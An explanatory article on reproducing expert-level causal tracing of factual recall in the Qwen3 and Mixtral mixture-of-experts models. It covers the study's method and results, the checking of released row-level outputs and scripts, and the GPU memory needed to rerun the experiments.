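# Reproducing causal tracing experiments on large sparse mixture-of-experts models

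## Causal tracing in a mixture-of-experts model

Causal tracing locates the parts of a language model that support a particular prediction. The experimenter damages the model's input so that the prediction fails, then restores internal values one at a time from an undamaged run and records which ones bring the prediction back. Researchers developed the method on dense models, in which the whole network processes every piece of text. Many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which splits part of each layer into sub-networks called experts and runs only a few of them at a time.

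That design lets researchers use causal tracing to trace a result more precisely, to the expert responsible for it. It also makes the experiments hard to repeat. The models fill one or more data-centre GPUs, the code has to access the internals of layers that each software library builds differently, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts run. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) faced all of these problems in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They traced factual recall in two public MoE models and found one expert that stood out in the first model and none in the second. They released scripts and case-by-case results but no model weights. They are due to present the work in late October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

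### Tokens, layers and experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The computation depends on billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. A checkpoint is one saved version of those weights. Anyone repeating an experiment needs the exact checkpoint, because one model name often covers several. Lu and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the pretrained checkpoint, and a result about it may not hold for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which received further training.

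Between the prompt and the logits lies a stack of layers. Each token position has a list of numbers attached to it, its hidden state, and each layer adds two updates to that list. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write this as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

Attention makes the first update, which brings in information from earlier positions. A feed-forward network then makes the second update at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into logits for the next token. Because each update is added to the hidden state, an experimenter can subtract or replace one part's update and let the later layers run as usual.

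An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, plus a router. The router multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix of its own and so obtains one score $r_j$ for each expert $j$. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-$k$ selection) and ignores the others. The selected ones are the active experts for that token in that layer. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, give the rest of the calculation, with $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of active experts and $f_j(h)$ for the output of expert $j$:

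$$g_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{j' \in \mathcal{E}} e^{r_{j'}}}, \qquad y = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{E}} g_j \, f_j(h)$$

The layer's output $y$ is a weighted sum of the active experts' outputs, with weights that add up to one. If a router keeps two experts and the two best scores are 3 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. An expert that scored 1.99 adds nothing, but with a score of 2.01 it would have received a weight of 0.27.

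Some models instead compute the weights over all experts first and never rescale them after the selection, so the active weights sum to less than one (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026, *Mixture-of-Experts*). Code that assumes the wrong convention will scale every expert's contribution incorrectly.

The two models in the study differ greatly in how finely they divide their layers into experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base has 48 MoE layers with 128 experts each, and its router picks eight per token. The model uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Some MoE designs add shared experts, which run for every token, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the Qwen3 models have none. Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, introduced by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), has 32 layers with eight experts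 each, and its router picks two per token. A Mixtral layer can therefore use 28 different pairs of experts, while a Qwen3 layer can use about 1.4 trillion different sets of eight.

To read or change any of these values, the experimenter needs a hook, a piece of code that the software calls while the model runs. A hook on an MoE layer receives the layer's output and can save it to memory or return a replacement, which the later layers then use in their computations.

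### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran each prompt in three ways.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves its hidden states.
2. In the noised run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves, which is usually enough to lose the correct answer.
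3. In the patched run, the noise stays in place, but a hook overwrites one internal value with its saved clean version. Everything after that point runs on.

If the patched run gives "Seattle" a higher probability than the noised run did, the restored value contributed to the prediction. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a dense model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward updates at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention updates recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

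Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which covers any experiment that puts a value from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the conclusion depends on the direction of the transfer. Putting clean values into a damaged run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting damaged values into a clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary. Neither result implies the other. If a model needs both components A and B, restoring only one has no effect, so both look unimportant. If either component is enough, damaging only one has no effect. Causal tracing is a sufficiency test. Because a clean value from a late layer is computed from clean values in every earlier layer, restoring it can also repair a prediction when the important step happened much earlier.

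The choice of measure also affects the results. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, but many later experiments use the difference between two logits. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two measures on feed-forward patches in GPT-2 XL. When they used noise as the corruption, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens by probability, but only 0.77 times by logit difference. Changing the measure changed which tokens had the larger effect, so a reproduction that switches measures is a different experiment.

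### From a layer to an expert

Patching the whole output of an MoE layer mixes up the contributions of all its active experts. The router's weights set how much each expert counts in the sum, but using them to separate the contributions is unreliable. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert can be selected and then output something close to zero. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested this approach directly in three other MoE models, comparing four common statistics of expert use with the effects of removing experts at individual tokens. The statistics did not predict which removals changed the output, apart from one narrow effect in one layer of one model. Separating the contributions therefore requires intervening on the expert itself, and Lu and colleagues designed a way to do this.

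Their facts come from CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues built. Each record has a subject, a prompt, a true answer and a false one. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true next token is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan". For a prompt $x$ with true answer $a_t$ and false answer $a_f$, the measure is the difference between their logits $\ell_x$:

$$\Delta(x; a_t, a_f) = \ell_x(a_t) - \ell_x(a_f)$$

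This difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. A rise of 1 means the true answer has become about 2.7 times as probable relative to the false one.

The noised run follows Meng and colleagues, with Gaussian noise on the subject's tokens at three times the standard deviation of the embedding matrix and one random draw per fact. The patch goes elsewhere, however. Lu and colleagues restore the output of one MoE layer at the final position of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer, and not at the subject. The rescue of layer $\ell$ is the resulting gain:

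$$\text{Rescue}_\ell = \Delta_{\text{patched},\ell} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}$$

Next comes the single expert. To find what expert $e$ contributed, they compute the layer's output with it and without it, and take the difference:

$$c_e(x) = \text{MoEOut}(x) - \text{MoEOut}_{\setminus e}(x)$$

They switch the expert off under fixed routing, so no other expert replaces it and the remaining experts keep their weights. Other ways of switching an expert off would measure something else. With routing fixed, every other term in the weighted sum cancels, and $c_e(x)$ is $g_e f_e(h)$, the expert's output times its weight. It is zero for an expert that the router did not select.

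The expert patch vector is the difference between the expert's contributions in the clean and the noised run:

$$\delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noised}})$$

A hook adds $\delta_e$ to the layer's output in the noised run, which replaces the expert's noised contribution with its clean one and leaves the other experts' contributions unchanged. If the router selected the expert in the clean run but not in the noised run, the patch adds the expert's whole clean contribution. The expert's rescue is again the rise in the logit difference.

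A positive rescue on its own would not single the expert out, because any active expert in that layer might do as well. Specificity compares the chosen expert $e^{*}$ with a control set $\mathcal{R}$ of other experts that were active for the same prompt in the same layer:

$$\text{Spec} = \text{Rescue}(e^{*}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \text{Rescue}(r)$$

The control set contains three randomly chosen active experts per prompt for Qwen3, but it contains one for Mixtral because only two experts are active in that model.

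### The design of the study

Lu and colleagues shuffled the CounterFact records and went through them until they had 256 usable facts for each model. A usable fact has true and false answers of one token each, a clean logit difference of at least 1.0, and a drop of at least 0.5 under noise. Each model has its own list of facts because the two models tokenize text differently and compute different logits.

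They then divided each list into 128 discovery cases and 128 validation cases. Using only the discovery cases, they chose the layer with the highest average rescue, then the expert in that layer with the highest average rescue among those active in at least 64 of the 128 cases. Without that threshold, an expert active in only two cases could be chosen by chance. They tested only that layer and expert on the validation cases. The split is needed because the best of 48 layers on any set of cases will look better on those cases than it really is.

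These are averages over the validation cases, with bootstrap confidence intervals in brackets. A bootstrap interval shows how much an average varies across thousands of random redraws of the same number of cases, with repeats allowed.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Layer rescue | +0.901 [+0.752, +1.053] | +0.457 [+0.331, +0.579] |
| Selected expert | 69 | 6 |
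| Expert rescue | +0.463 [+0.344, +0.590] | +0.099 [+0.018, +0.175] |
| Specificity | +0.400 [+0.276, +0.533] | −0.175 [−0.284, −0.072] |

### Qwen3: one expert stands out

Restoring the output of layer 44 raises the logit difference by 0.901 on average, which multiplies the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false answer's by about 2.5 ($e^{0.901} \approx 2.46$). The noise lowers the logit difference by 5.7 on average in these cases, so restoring the layer recovers roughly a sixth of the loss. The effect is still larger than at neighbouring layers, with layer 42 next at +0.592.

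Expert 69 alone accounts for about half of the layer's rescue, although seven other experts are active beside it. The controls average only about +0.06. An expert might rescue more just because it has a large router weight, so Lu and colleagues compared expert 69 with the active expert closest to it in weight. In the 116 validation cases where expert 69 was active, its advantage was +0.459 [+0.322, +0.607]. A longer patch vector might also rescue more because of its length. When they shrank both patches to the length of the shorter one, the advantage fell to +0.188 [+0.119, +0.259]. More than half of the advantage is therefore associated with patch length, but the remainder is clearly above zero.

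They also repeated the selection with five splits of the cases and five activity thresholds. Expert 69 was selected all 25 times, which rules out a lucky split. But all 25 selections drew on the same 256 facts, so they are not independent confirmations.

Expert 69's effect varies considerably between cases. It ranked first among the active experts in its layer in 53 of 115 cases, fewer than half. The effect also depends heavily on the kind of fact. Mean rescue was +1.387 for a person's place of work, +1.240 for the administrative region of a place, and +1.073 for a country, but only +0.018 for genre and +0.042 for the position a person plays in a sport, where specificity was below zero. Each of these groups has only five to seven cases, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but expert 69 may be better described as an expert that matters for facts about places than as an expert for facts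 in general.

The router also selected this expert in 116 of the 128 validation prompts, compared with about eight if it used all 128 experts evenly. The activity threshold favours frequently selected experts, and one that runs on nearly every prompt of a given form might respond to the form more than to the fact. However, Lu and colleagues describe the effect as matched to the fact, and report that the patch also raises the true token's probability and its rank among all tokens.

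Work on a closely related checkpoint, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gives some independent evidence that an expert's identity matters. Athmaram and colleagues forced the model to use particular experts, each at about the weight a top-ranked expert normally receives. Experts that usually process religious words raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its usual value, while random experts did not raise it. This is only weak evidence about a single expert in layer 44, because they steered sixteen middle layers at once and found that the effect came from many layers together.

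In these filtered Qwen3 prompts, the clean contribution of expert 69 in layer 44 is enough to restore part of the preference for the true answer, and it restores more than the contributions of other active experts in that layer do on average. Lu and colleagues say they are not claiming to have found a universal factual expert or a full circuit from subject to answer. They searched for experts only in the selected layer, so they may have missed useful ones elsewhere. The result also does not show where the model stores the fact. The patch acts at the final position in one of the last layers, and Meng and colleagues had already found strong effects at the last token in the last layers of GPT-2 XL and thought them unsurprising. Their discovery was the earlier site, at the subject, which the Qwen3 experiment does not test.

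### Mixtral: a pair, but no single expert

Restoring a whole layer also works in Mixtral, but the best layer to restore is less clear. Layer 19 worked best on the discovery cases, while layer 21 did slightly better on the validation cases (+0.496 against +0.457). Lu and colleagues therefore describe a band of middle layers rather than one decisive layer.

The selected expert, expert 6, fails the specificity test. Its clean contribution helps a little, but less than that of the other active experts. The headline difference of −0.175 covers all 128 validation cases, but the router selected expert 6 in only 83 of them. In the other 45, its rescue counts as zero while the control expert still gets its full score. These 45 cases average about −0.35 and account for about 70 per cent of the total difference. In the 83 cases where expert 6 ran, the difference from the other active expert was −0.081,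 with an interval from −0.214 to +0.042 that includes zero. With patches of equal length, the difference in those 83 cases was −0.062 [−0.130, −0.003], an interval that barely excludes zero. These results support only the claim that expert 6 is no better than its partner when it is active.

Lu and colleagues therefore asked whether the active experts carry the effect jointly. Summing the patch vectors of the two experts active in the clean run gave a rescue of +0.461 [+0.343, +0.572], practically the same as restoring the whole layer. Summing those of every expert active in either the clean or the noised run gave +0.490 [+0.367, +0.613].

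Tempting as it is to read this as a discovery, most of it follows from the definitions. Let $S_c$ be the experts active in the clean run and $S_n$ those active in the noised run. The layer's output is the sum of its experts' contributions, so

$$\sum_{e \in S_c \cup S_n} \delta_e = \text{MoEOut}(x_{\text{clean}}) - \text{MoEOut}(x_{\text{noised}})$$

Adding this sum to the noised output produces the clean output, so this intervention is the same as the layer patch. The revised paper therefore treats these figures as a check on the reconstruction, not as evidence about particular experts. In exact arithmetic the rescue should have been +0.457, the same as for the layer, but the published value is +0.490. Rounding or small differences between runs of the model could account for the gap, and a rerun ought to explain it.

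The informative comparison is between the clean pair and other pairs of experts. Lu and colleagues averaged within each type of fact first, so that common types would not dominate. The clean pair beat the mean of eight random pairs drawn from all the layer's experts by +0.303 [+0.217, +0.385]. This baseline was probably easy to beat, because many random pairs include an expert that runs in neither the clean nor the noised run, and such an expert contributes zero by definition. A harder comparison uses only experts that were active in at least one of the two runs. This was possible in the 70 of 128 cases where the noise had changed the selection, and the clean pair still beat the other pairs by +0.176 [+0.068, +0.281].

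The routed pair therefore does better as a set than the average alternative, but neither member has been shown to be sufficient alone. According to the paper, this does not mean that the pair beats every alternative, and it is not evidence of synergy, meaning an effect beyond the sum of the two contributions. The paper also draws no general lesson about fine-grained and coarse-grained MoE models from the contrast with Qwen3, because the two models differ in training, tokens, routing and retained facts. It treats them as two case studies.

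### Four ways to check the result

Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that reproducing the full experiments requires "large sparse MoE checkpoints and implementation-specific hooks", and that it takes considerable computing power even with their scripts and results. The resources needed to check the work depend on the kind of check.

A recomputation recalculates the published statistics from the released row-level outputs, which contain one record per test case, without running a model. A rerun executes the original code on the same checkpoint to test whether it produces the same records. A reimplementation tests the same claim on the same checkpoint with independently written code, so it can expose a mistake in the original hooks that a rerun would repeat. A replication on new material tests the claim with new noise draws, new facts or another model. Only a replication can show whether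 expert 69 matters beyond the 256 prompts used to identify it.

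## Checking results from released scripts and row-level outputs

Recomputation requires the fewest resources of the four checks, because it needs only a laptop and the released files. Lu and colleagues released their scripts, their row-level results, and the identifiers of the CounterFact records they kept. How much a reader can verify from such files depends mostly on which columns the row-level results include.

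### The case for publishing rows

A published average can hide large differences between groups of cases. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, give the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 per cent accuracy but was wrong for 34.5 per cent of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8 per cent of men with lighter skin. They asked researchers to publish every recorded result for each system on each test case, together with the labels and annotated features of the cases. A 2018 analysis they cite found that only 4 per cent of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. Researchers got little credit for cleaning and documenting the files, and some feared that others would find flaws in their systems or publish first.

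A more recent position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), argues that such releases should be the default and proposes a common format for them. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each record includes the model's settings and stores the original test item separately from the prompt the model received. One example uses reasoning puzzles about which animal is afraid of which. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by how the models performed on them, the groups largely followed the correct answer: sheep in one, wolf in another, and mouse and cat in a third. Some of the difference between models therefore seems to come from a preference for naming certain animals rather than skill at deduction.

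The paper answers two objections. The first is that published test items leak into training data. It replies that a standard format helps developers filter the items out, and that authors can withhold some items or delay release. This worry hardly applies to the tracing study, because CounterFact has been public since 2022. The second objection is the extra work. The responses already exist once the evaluation has run, so they only need to be converted, checked and uploaded. For Qwen3, eight active experts in one layer across 256 facts make 2,048 expert-level records, which is a small file.

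Both papers are proposals that no one is required to follow. They are also written for ordinary evaluations, where each row holds a response and a score. In a patching experiment, each row must also record the intervention.

### What a row should contain

| Field | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Case ID and split | Look up the prompt, and confirm that no discovery case reappears in validation |
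| Relation (the type of fact) | Average by type of fact, and compute intervals that treat each type as a unit |
| Clean, noised and patched logit differences | Test each case against the filters, and recompute every rescue by subtraction |
| Active experts in both runs | Count how often an expert ran, and find the cases where noise changed the selection |
| Router weights in both runs | Compare an expert with the active expert closest to it in weight |
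| Rescue of every active expert | Rank the experts, repeat the selection, and replace random controls with all the alternatives |
| Patch norm (the length of the patch vector) | See whether longer patches rescue more |
| Seed | Redraw the same controls, and regenerate the same noise in a later rerun |

Saving the two logits separately is better than saving only their difference, because the difference also rises when the false answer merely becomes less likely. Authors are most likely to leave out the column that records the rescue of every active expert. The headline specificity needs only expert 69 and three random controls per prompt, but a reader can't tell from those values alone whether another expert had a larger rescue.

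Readers also need the rejected records to check the filtering. Lu and colleagues went through 390 facts to find 256 usable ones for Qwen3, and through 581 to find 256 for Mixtral. Without the 134 and 325 rejected facts and their logit differences, a reader can confirm that the retained facts pass the filters but not that the rejected ones failed.

### Which analyses need the model

With the complete row-level outputs, a reader can recompute all the averages in the main results and their bootstrap intervals, which use 5,000 resamples of the cases. The averages should match to the last published digit, but the interval endpoints may differ by a few thousandths if the random resamples differ.

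The same rows are enough for the sign-flip tests, which estimate how often chance alone would put the average specificity this far from zero. The script gives each case's specificity a random plus or minus sign, takes the average, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed average.

The script also has relation-clustered versions, because twenty prompts about countries, for example, are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. These versions average within each relation first, then resample or flip whole relations. On this stricter test, the specificity of Qwen3's expert 69 stays positive (p = 0.0012) and that of Mixtral's expert 6 stays negative (p = 0.031).

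The comparison with the active expert closest in router weight also needs no new run if the rows include the router weights and all the rescues. The equal-length version of that comparison requires a new run because later layers don't respond in strict proportion to the patch, so halving a patch may not halve its rescue.

Testing new noise levels also requires running the model, for the same reason. Lu and colleagues reran the Qwen3 validation cases with noise at one, two, three and four times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and expert 69's rescue was +0.098, +0.406, +0.459 and +0.478, respectively. Those values couldn't have been calculated from rows at a single noise level. Once the model has been run, though, dividing each rescue by what the noise removed shows that the expert restores about 8 per cent of the loss at each level.

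Testing other corruptions, such as swapping in a different subject, also requires new runs. So does testing patches from another fact, which gave a rescue of −0.032, compared with +0.463 for the matching fact. Checking pairs of experts in Mixtral requires a row for each pair, because the rescue from patching two experts together may not equal the sum of their separate rescues.

One large extension of this sort used looser filters to collect 512 facts per model and repeated the whole procedure. For Qwen3, 241 of the 256 validation facts lay outside the original set, and the specificity of expert 69 on this new material was +0.380 [+0.259, +0.509]. This is better evidence that the effect extends beyond the original prompts than any recomputation could provide.

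### Selecting the expert 25 times

The selection of expert 69 is the most interesting result to recompute, because a reader can repeat the selection as well as the average that followed from it. Lu and colleagues split the 256 Qwen3 facts with five random seeds and applied the same selection rule to each split at five activity thresholds (32, 48, 64, 80 and 96 discovery cases).

All 25 settings selected expert 69. Its validation rescue averaged +0.398 and its specificity +0.344, somewhat below the headline values of +0.463 and +0.400, so the published split appears to have been favourable.

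The 25 agreements amount to only five tests, one per split, because the result at the lowest threshold determines the other four. The clean run used expert 69 in 228 of the 256 cases. Even if all 28 remaining cases fell into the discovery half, expert 69 would still be active in 100 cases there, enough to pass the highest threshold, 96. Raising the threshold can therefore only remove other experts, so if expert 69 wins a split at a threshold of 32, it must also win at 48, 64, 80 and 96.

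A second, more demanding check divides the relations into five groups, selects the expert using four of them, and measures it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Expert 69 was selected all five times, with a rescue of +0.443 and a specificity of +0.388 on the relations left out. An expert that won only because of, say, facts about countries would probably have failed this check. Readers can repeat both checks if their files give the rescue of every active expert in all 256 cases. To let the layer vary as well, they would need the rescue of all 48 layers for each case.

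### A worked example with invented numbers

The eight rows below are invented and don't describe a real model. They are all for one selected expert, and "Controls" is the mean rescue of the other active experts in the same layer.

| Case | Relation | Clean | Noised | Patched | Rescue | Controls | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | country | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
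| 2 | country | 5.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | country | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| 4 | language | 3.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 5 | language | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 6 | genre | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 7 | genre | 3.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 8 | genre | 4.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Each rescue is the patched value minus the noised value. The eight rescues add up to 3.2, so the mean rescue is 3.2 / 8 = +0.40. Subtracting the controls' mean of +0.10 gives a mean specificity of +0.30.

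The bootstrap interval comes from drawing eight rows at random with replacement, averaging their specificities, and repeating this many times. Eight rows allow $8^8$ = 16,777,216 equally likely draws, few enough for a computer to count them all. The middle 95 per cent of the averages run from +0.025 to +0.600, so the interval just excludes zero.

The sign-flip test gives weaker evidence. Eight numbers can have plus or minus signs in 256 combinations, and 32 of these give an average at least 0.30 away from zero. The p-value is therefore 32 / 256 = 0.125, which most researchers would not call significant. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are very few rows, so the interval deserves less trust here. This problem is much smaller with 128 cases, but it still matters for a relation with only five or six.

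When the eight cases are clustered by relation, specificity averages +0.77 for countries, +0.20 for languages and −0.10 for genres. The mean of these three averages is +0.29, almost the same as before, but resampling the three relations with replacement gives an interval from −0.10 to +0.77. With only three relations, the sample provides very little evidence about specificity in other relations.

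If the router did not select the expert in case 6 in either run, the expert's rescue there is zero by definition, and dropping the case would raise the mean specificity to +0.37. Lu and colleagues keep such cases in their headline figures, so a reader who drops them will get different numbers and may wrongly conclude that the paper is mistaken.

### Checking the published figures by hand

Readers can check some of the paper's figures with arithmetic alone. The patch raises the true answer's logit by 0.394 and lowers the false one's by 0.069, which adds up to 0.463. Dividing that by the layer's rescue of 0.901 gives expert 69's published share, 51.4 per cent. The published proportions of scanned facts that proved usable are also correct, at 256 / 390 = 65.6 per cent for Qwen3 and 256 / 581 = 44.1 per cent for Mixtral. The true answer's probability improved in 67.2 per cent of the Qwen3 cases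 and its rank in 65.6 per cent. Both percentages must correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 128, and they do (86 and 84).

Other figures appear inconsistent because of how they were averaged or, possibly, rounded. The reported gain from restoring the whole layer instead of only expert 69 is +0.458, but the separate averages, 0.901 and 0.463, differ by 0.438. These figures don't conflict, because the +0.458 gives each relation equal weight, while the separate averages give each case equal weight. A second table gives the expert's share as 0.515 instead of 51.4 per cent. Rounding could explain this, since averages that round to 0.463 and 0.901 can have a ratio as high as 0.5147.

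The activity counts are harder to reconcile. Expert 69 was active in 112 discovery and 116 validation cases, 228 in total, but the check with left-out relations lists 229. In a replay of the validation cases at the original noise level, the expert was active in 115 cases instead of 116, and the rescue was +0.459 instead of +0.463. Perhaps expert 69 is at the edge of the top eight in a prompt or two, and tiny numerical differences move it in or out. Row-level outputs from each run would identify the prompts where its activity changed.

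Expert 69's rescue was also zero more often than inactivity can explain. It was exactly zero in 26 validation cases, but the expert was inactive in the clean run in only 12. So in at least 14 cases, the expert ran and the hook changed the layer's output, but the logit difference did not change at all. The paper notes that an expert can be inactive in the clean run and active in the noised one, but that would make zeros rarer.

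Coarse rounding inside the model is a better explanation, and the published averages support it. The paper reports expert 69's mean rescue for ten relations. Multiplying each mean by its number of cases gives the total rescue, and all ten totals are multiples of 1/16, within rounding. For genre, 7 × 0.018 is about 2/16. For country, 6 × 1.073 is about 103/16. By chance, only about one total in ten would fit. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, spaces values between 8 and 16 by 1/16. If the model produced its logits in that format, any effect much smaller than 1/16 could be rounded to zero. The row-level outputs would settle the question, because with this rounding every logit difference would be a multiple of the same fraction.

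### What rows cannot show

Results from a faulty experiment could pass all these checks. If a hook patched the second-to-last token instead of the last, or scaled each expert's output by the wrong router weight, the rows would record the wrong quantity, but every rescue would still equal the patched value minus the noised one, and every average would still match the paper. Some hook errors can be detected, for instance when the experts' contributions fail to add up to the layer's output, but only if the authors saved the values needed to test this.

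Row-level outputs can't prove which checkpoint produced them. Qwen3-30B-A3B and its Base version have the same number of layers and experts, so their result files would have the same columns. Authors should record a fingerprint of the weights, but a reader without the model can't verify that the fingerprinted weights produced the results. Running even a few of the released cases on the named checkpoint would test whether it produces the published values.

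### What scripts add, and how they fail

Scripts show which calculation was used when a paper's wording is ambiguous. "Highest mean rescue", for example, could mean the mean over the cases where an expert was active or over all discovery cases. If an expert is active in half the cases, with a rescue of 0.8 in each, its mean is 0.8 over the active cases but 0.4 over all cases, counting inactive ones as zero.

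Scripts often fail for mundane reasons, such as unrecorded model or library versions. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how well the experts of OLMoE, a small MoE model, encode moral content and how much noise destroys that encoding. Its release includes scripts and JSON output files, and it pins the software versions. But for most experiments it lists the model's revision as "main", which points to whatever version is current, and the seed for training the classifiers as "torch default", which gives a reader no number to reuse.

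A script can also contain a path to a folder that exists only on its author's computer. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026), a study of how small language models learn, includes a program that scans the release for such paths.

Manual choices do more damage, because the code may run without errors and still give a different answer. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) predict how long a network takes to generalise after memorising its training data. Their code defines the moment of memorisation in two ways, by accuracy and by loss. For one architecture, they also ended the measurement window earlier than usual, because 9 of 29 runs behaved irregularly after that point. They wrote both decisions down. Without those notes, a reader starting from the raw data could easily choose the other definition or the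 usual window and fail to match the paper.

### Four releases compared

| Release | Contents | Checks without rerunning the experiment | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Scripts, case IDs, row-level results | Averages, intervals and expert selection, if the rows are complete | Hooks and checkpoint remain untested |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Scripts, JSON outputs with settings and per-layer results | Per-layer figures and the averages built on them | Unfixed model revision and classifier seeds |
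| Murugan | Code, frozen settings, tests, result tables with checksums | Differences between training runs, intervals, file integrity | No checkpoints, step-by-step logs or machine records |
| Truong and colleagues | Raw and processed data, 16 numbered scripts, a map from results to scripts | The paper's numbers, in under two minutes on a CPU | Two different values for one result |

The OLMoE paper shows why output files are useful even when the text looks complete. Reblitz-Richardson writes in the text that the MoE model is 4.2 times as fragile as a comparable dense model, based on average noise thresholds of 0.92 and 3.81. The caption of his first figure gives 5.1 times, based on 0.84 and 4.25. Each ratio agrees with its own pair of averages, so recalculating the ratios doesn't show which is right. One pair may be left over from an earlier run, and the per-layer results in the JSON files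 should show which is current.

Murugan attaches a checksum to every result table, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. It detects accidental edits and mismatched versions, but not errors already in the table at release. Because he left out the checkpoints and step-by-step logs, a reader can recompute the comparison between runs but cannot trace a run's final score back through its training. The reported statistics are consistent with each other. In the larger model, his main intervention raises the loss by 0.0586, with a standardised effect size of 1.74 over five paired runs. From these three numbers, a reader can recompute his confidence interval of 0.0167 to 0.1005 to within 0.0001.

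The release by Truong and colleagues is the most convenient of the four. It includes a map that names the script and data file behind each result, and a single command that compares recomputed values with the paper's claims. But the map lists an average error of 28.6 per cent for one prediction method, while the main text gives 32.8 to 37.4 per cent. A verification script catches only the disagreements it was written to test for, so readers should still compare the output with the paper.

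Their two-minute check starts from saved results, so it doesn't test whether repeating the training runs would give the same results. Testing that requires retraining everything, which takes about 6.5 hours on one consumer graphics card. The OLMoE experiments take about 2.5 hours on a laptop. Rerunning the Qwen3 and Mixtral study is harder because it requires a machine that can hold the model.

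## Finding the memory, compute and access to run the model

Rerunning the Qwen3 experiment takes 61 GB of GPU memory for the weights and, by a rough estimate, a few hours on one GPU. Memory is the harder requirement because the model won't run without enough of it, while a slow processor only makes the rerun take longer.

### Memory

The memory that a model's weights fill depends on how many there are and how many bits the checkpoint uses for each:

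$$\text{memory in bytes} = \text{total weights} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base has 30.5 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes each, they take up 61 GB.

Running the model takes more than 6.6 GB, the size of the 3.3 billion weights that process any one token, because the router chooses experts again for every token in every layer. Each choice depends on a hidden state that doesn't exist until the earlier layers have run. If the router used the experts evenly, a ten-token prompt would need about 61 of the 128 experts in each layer, since $128 \times (1 - (120/128)^{10}) \approx 61$, and the next prompt would need a different set.

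Mixtral-8x7B has about 46.7 billion weights, which take up 93 GB at 16 bits, too much for a single 80 GB GPU. The total is less than the 56 billion its name suggests because only the feed-forward networks are repeated eight times, and the experts share all the other weights.

Current open models can be far larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights, with 32 billion active for each token, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion, and AINews (2026) reported 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 when Moonshot announced it in July.

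| Model | Total weights | GB at 16 bits | GB at 8 bits | GB at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 30.5 billion | 61 | 31 | 15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 46.7 billion | 93 | 47 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 | 2,800 | 1,400 |

Real files in the low-bit formats are somewhat larger, because they also contain scaling factors and usually keep some weights at higher precision.

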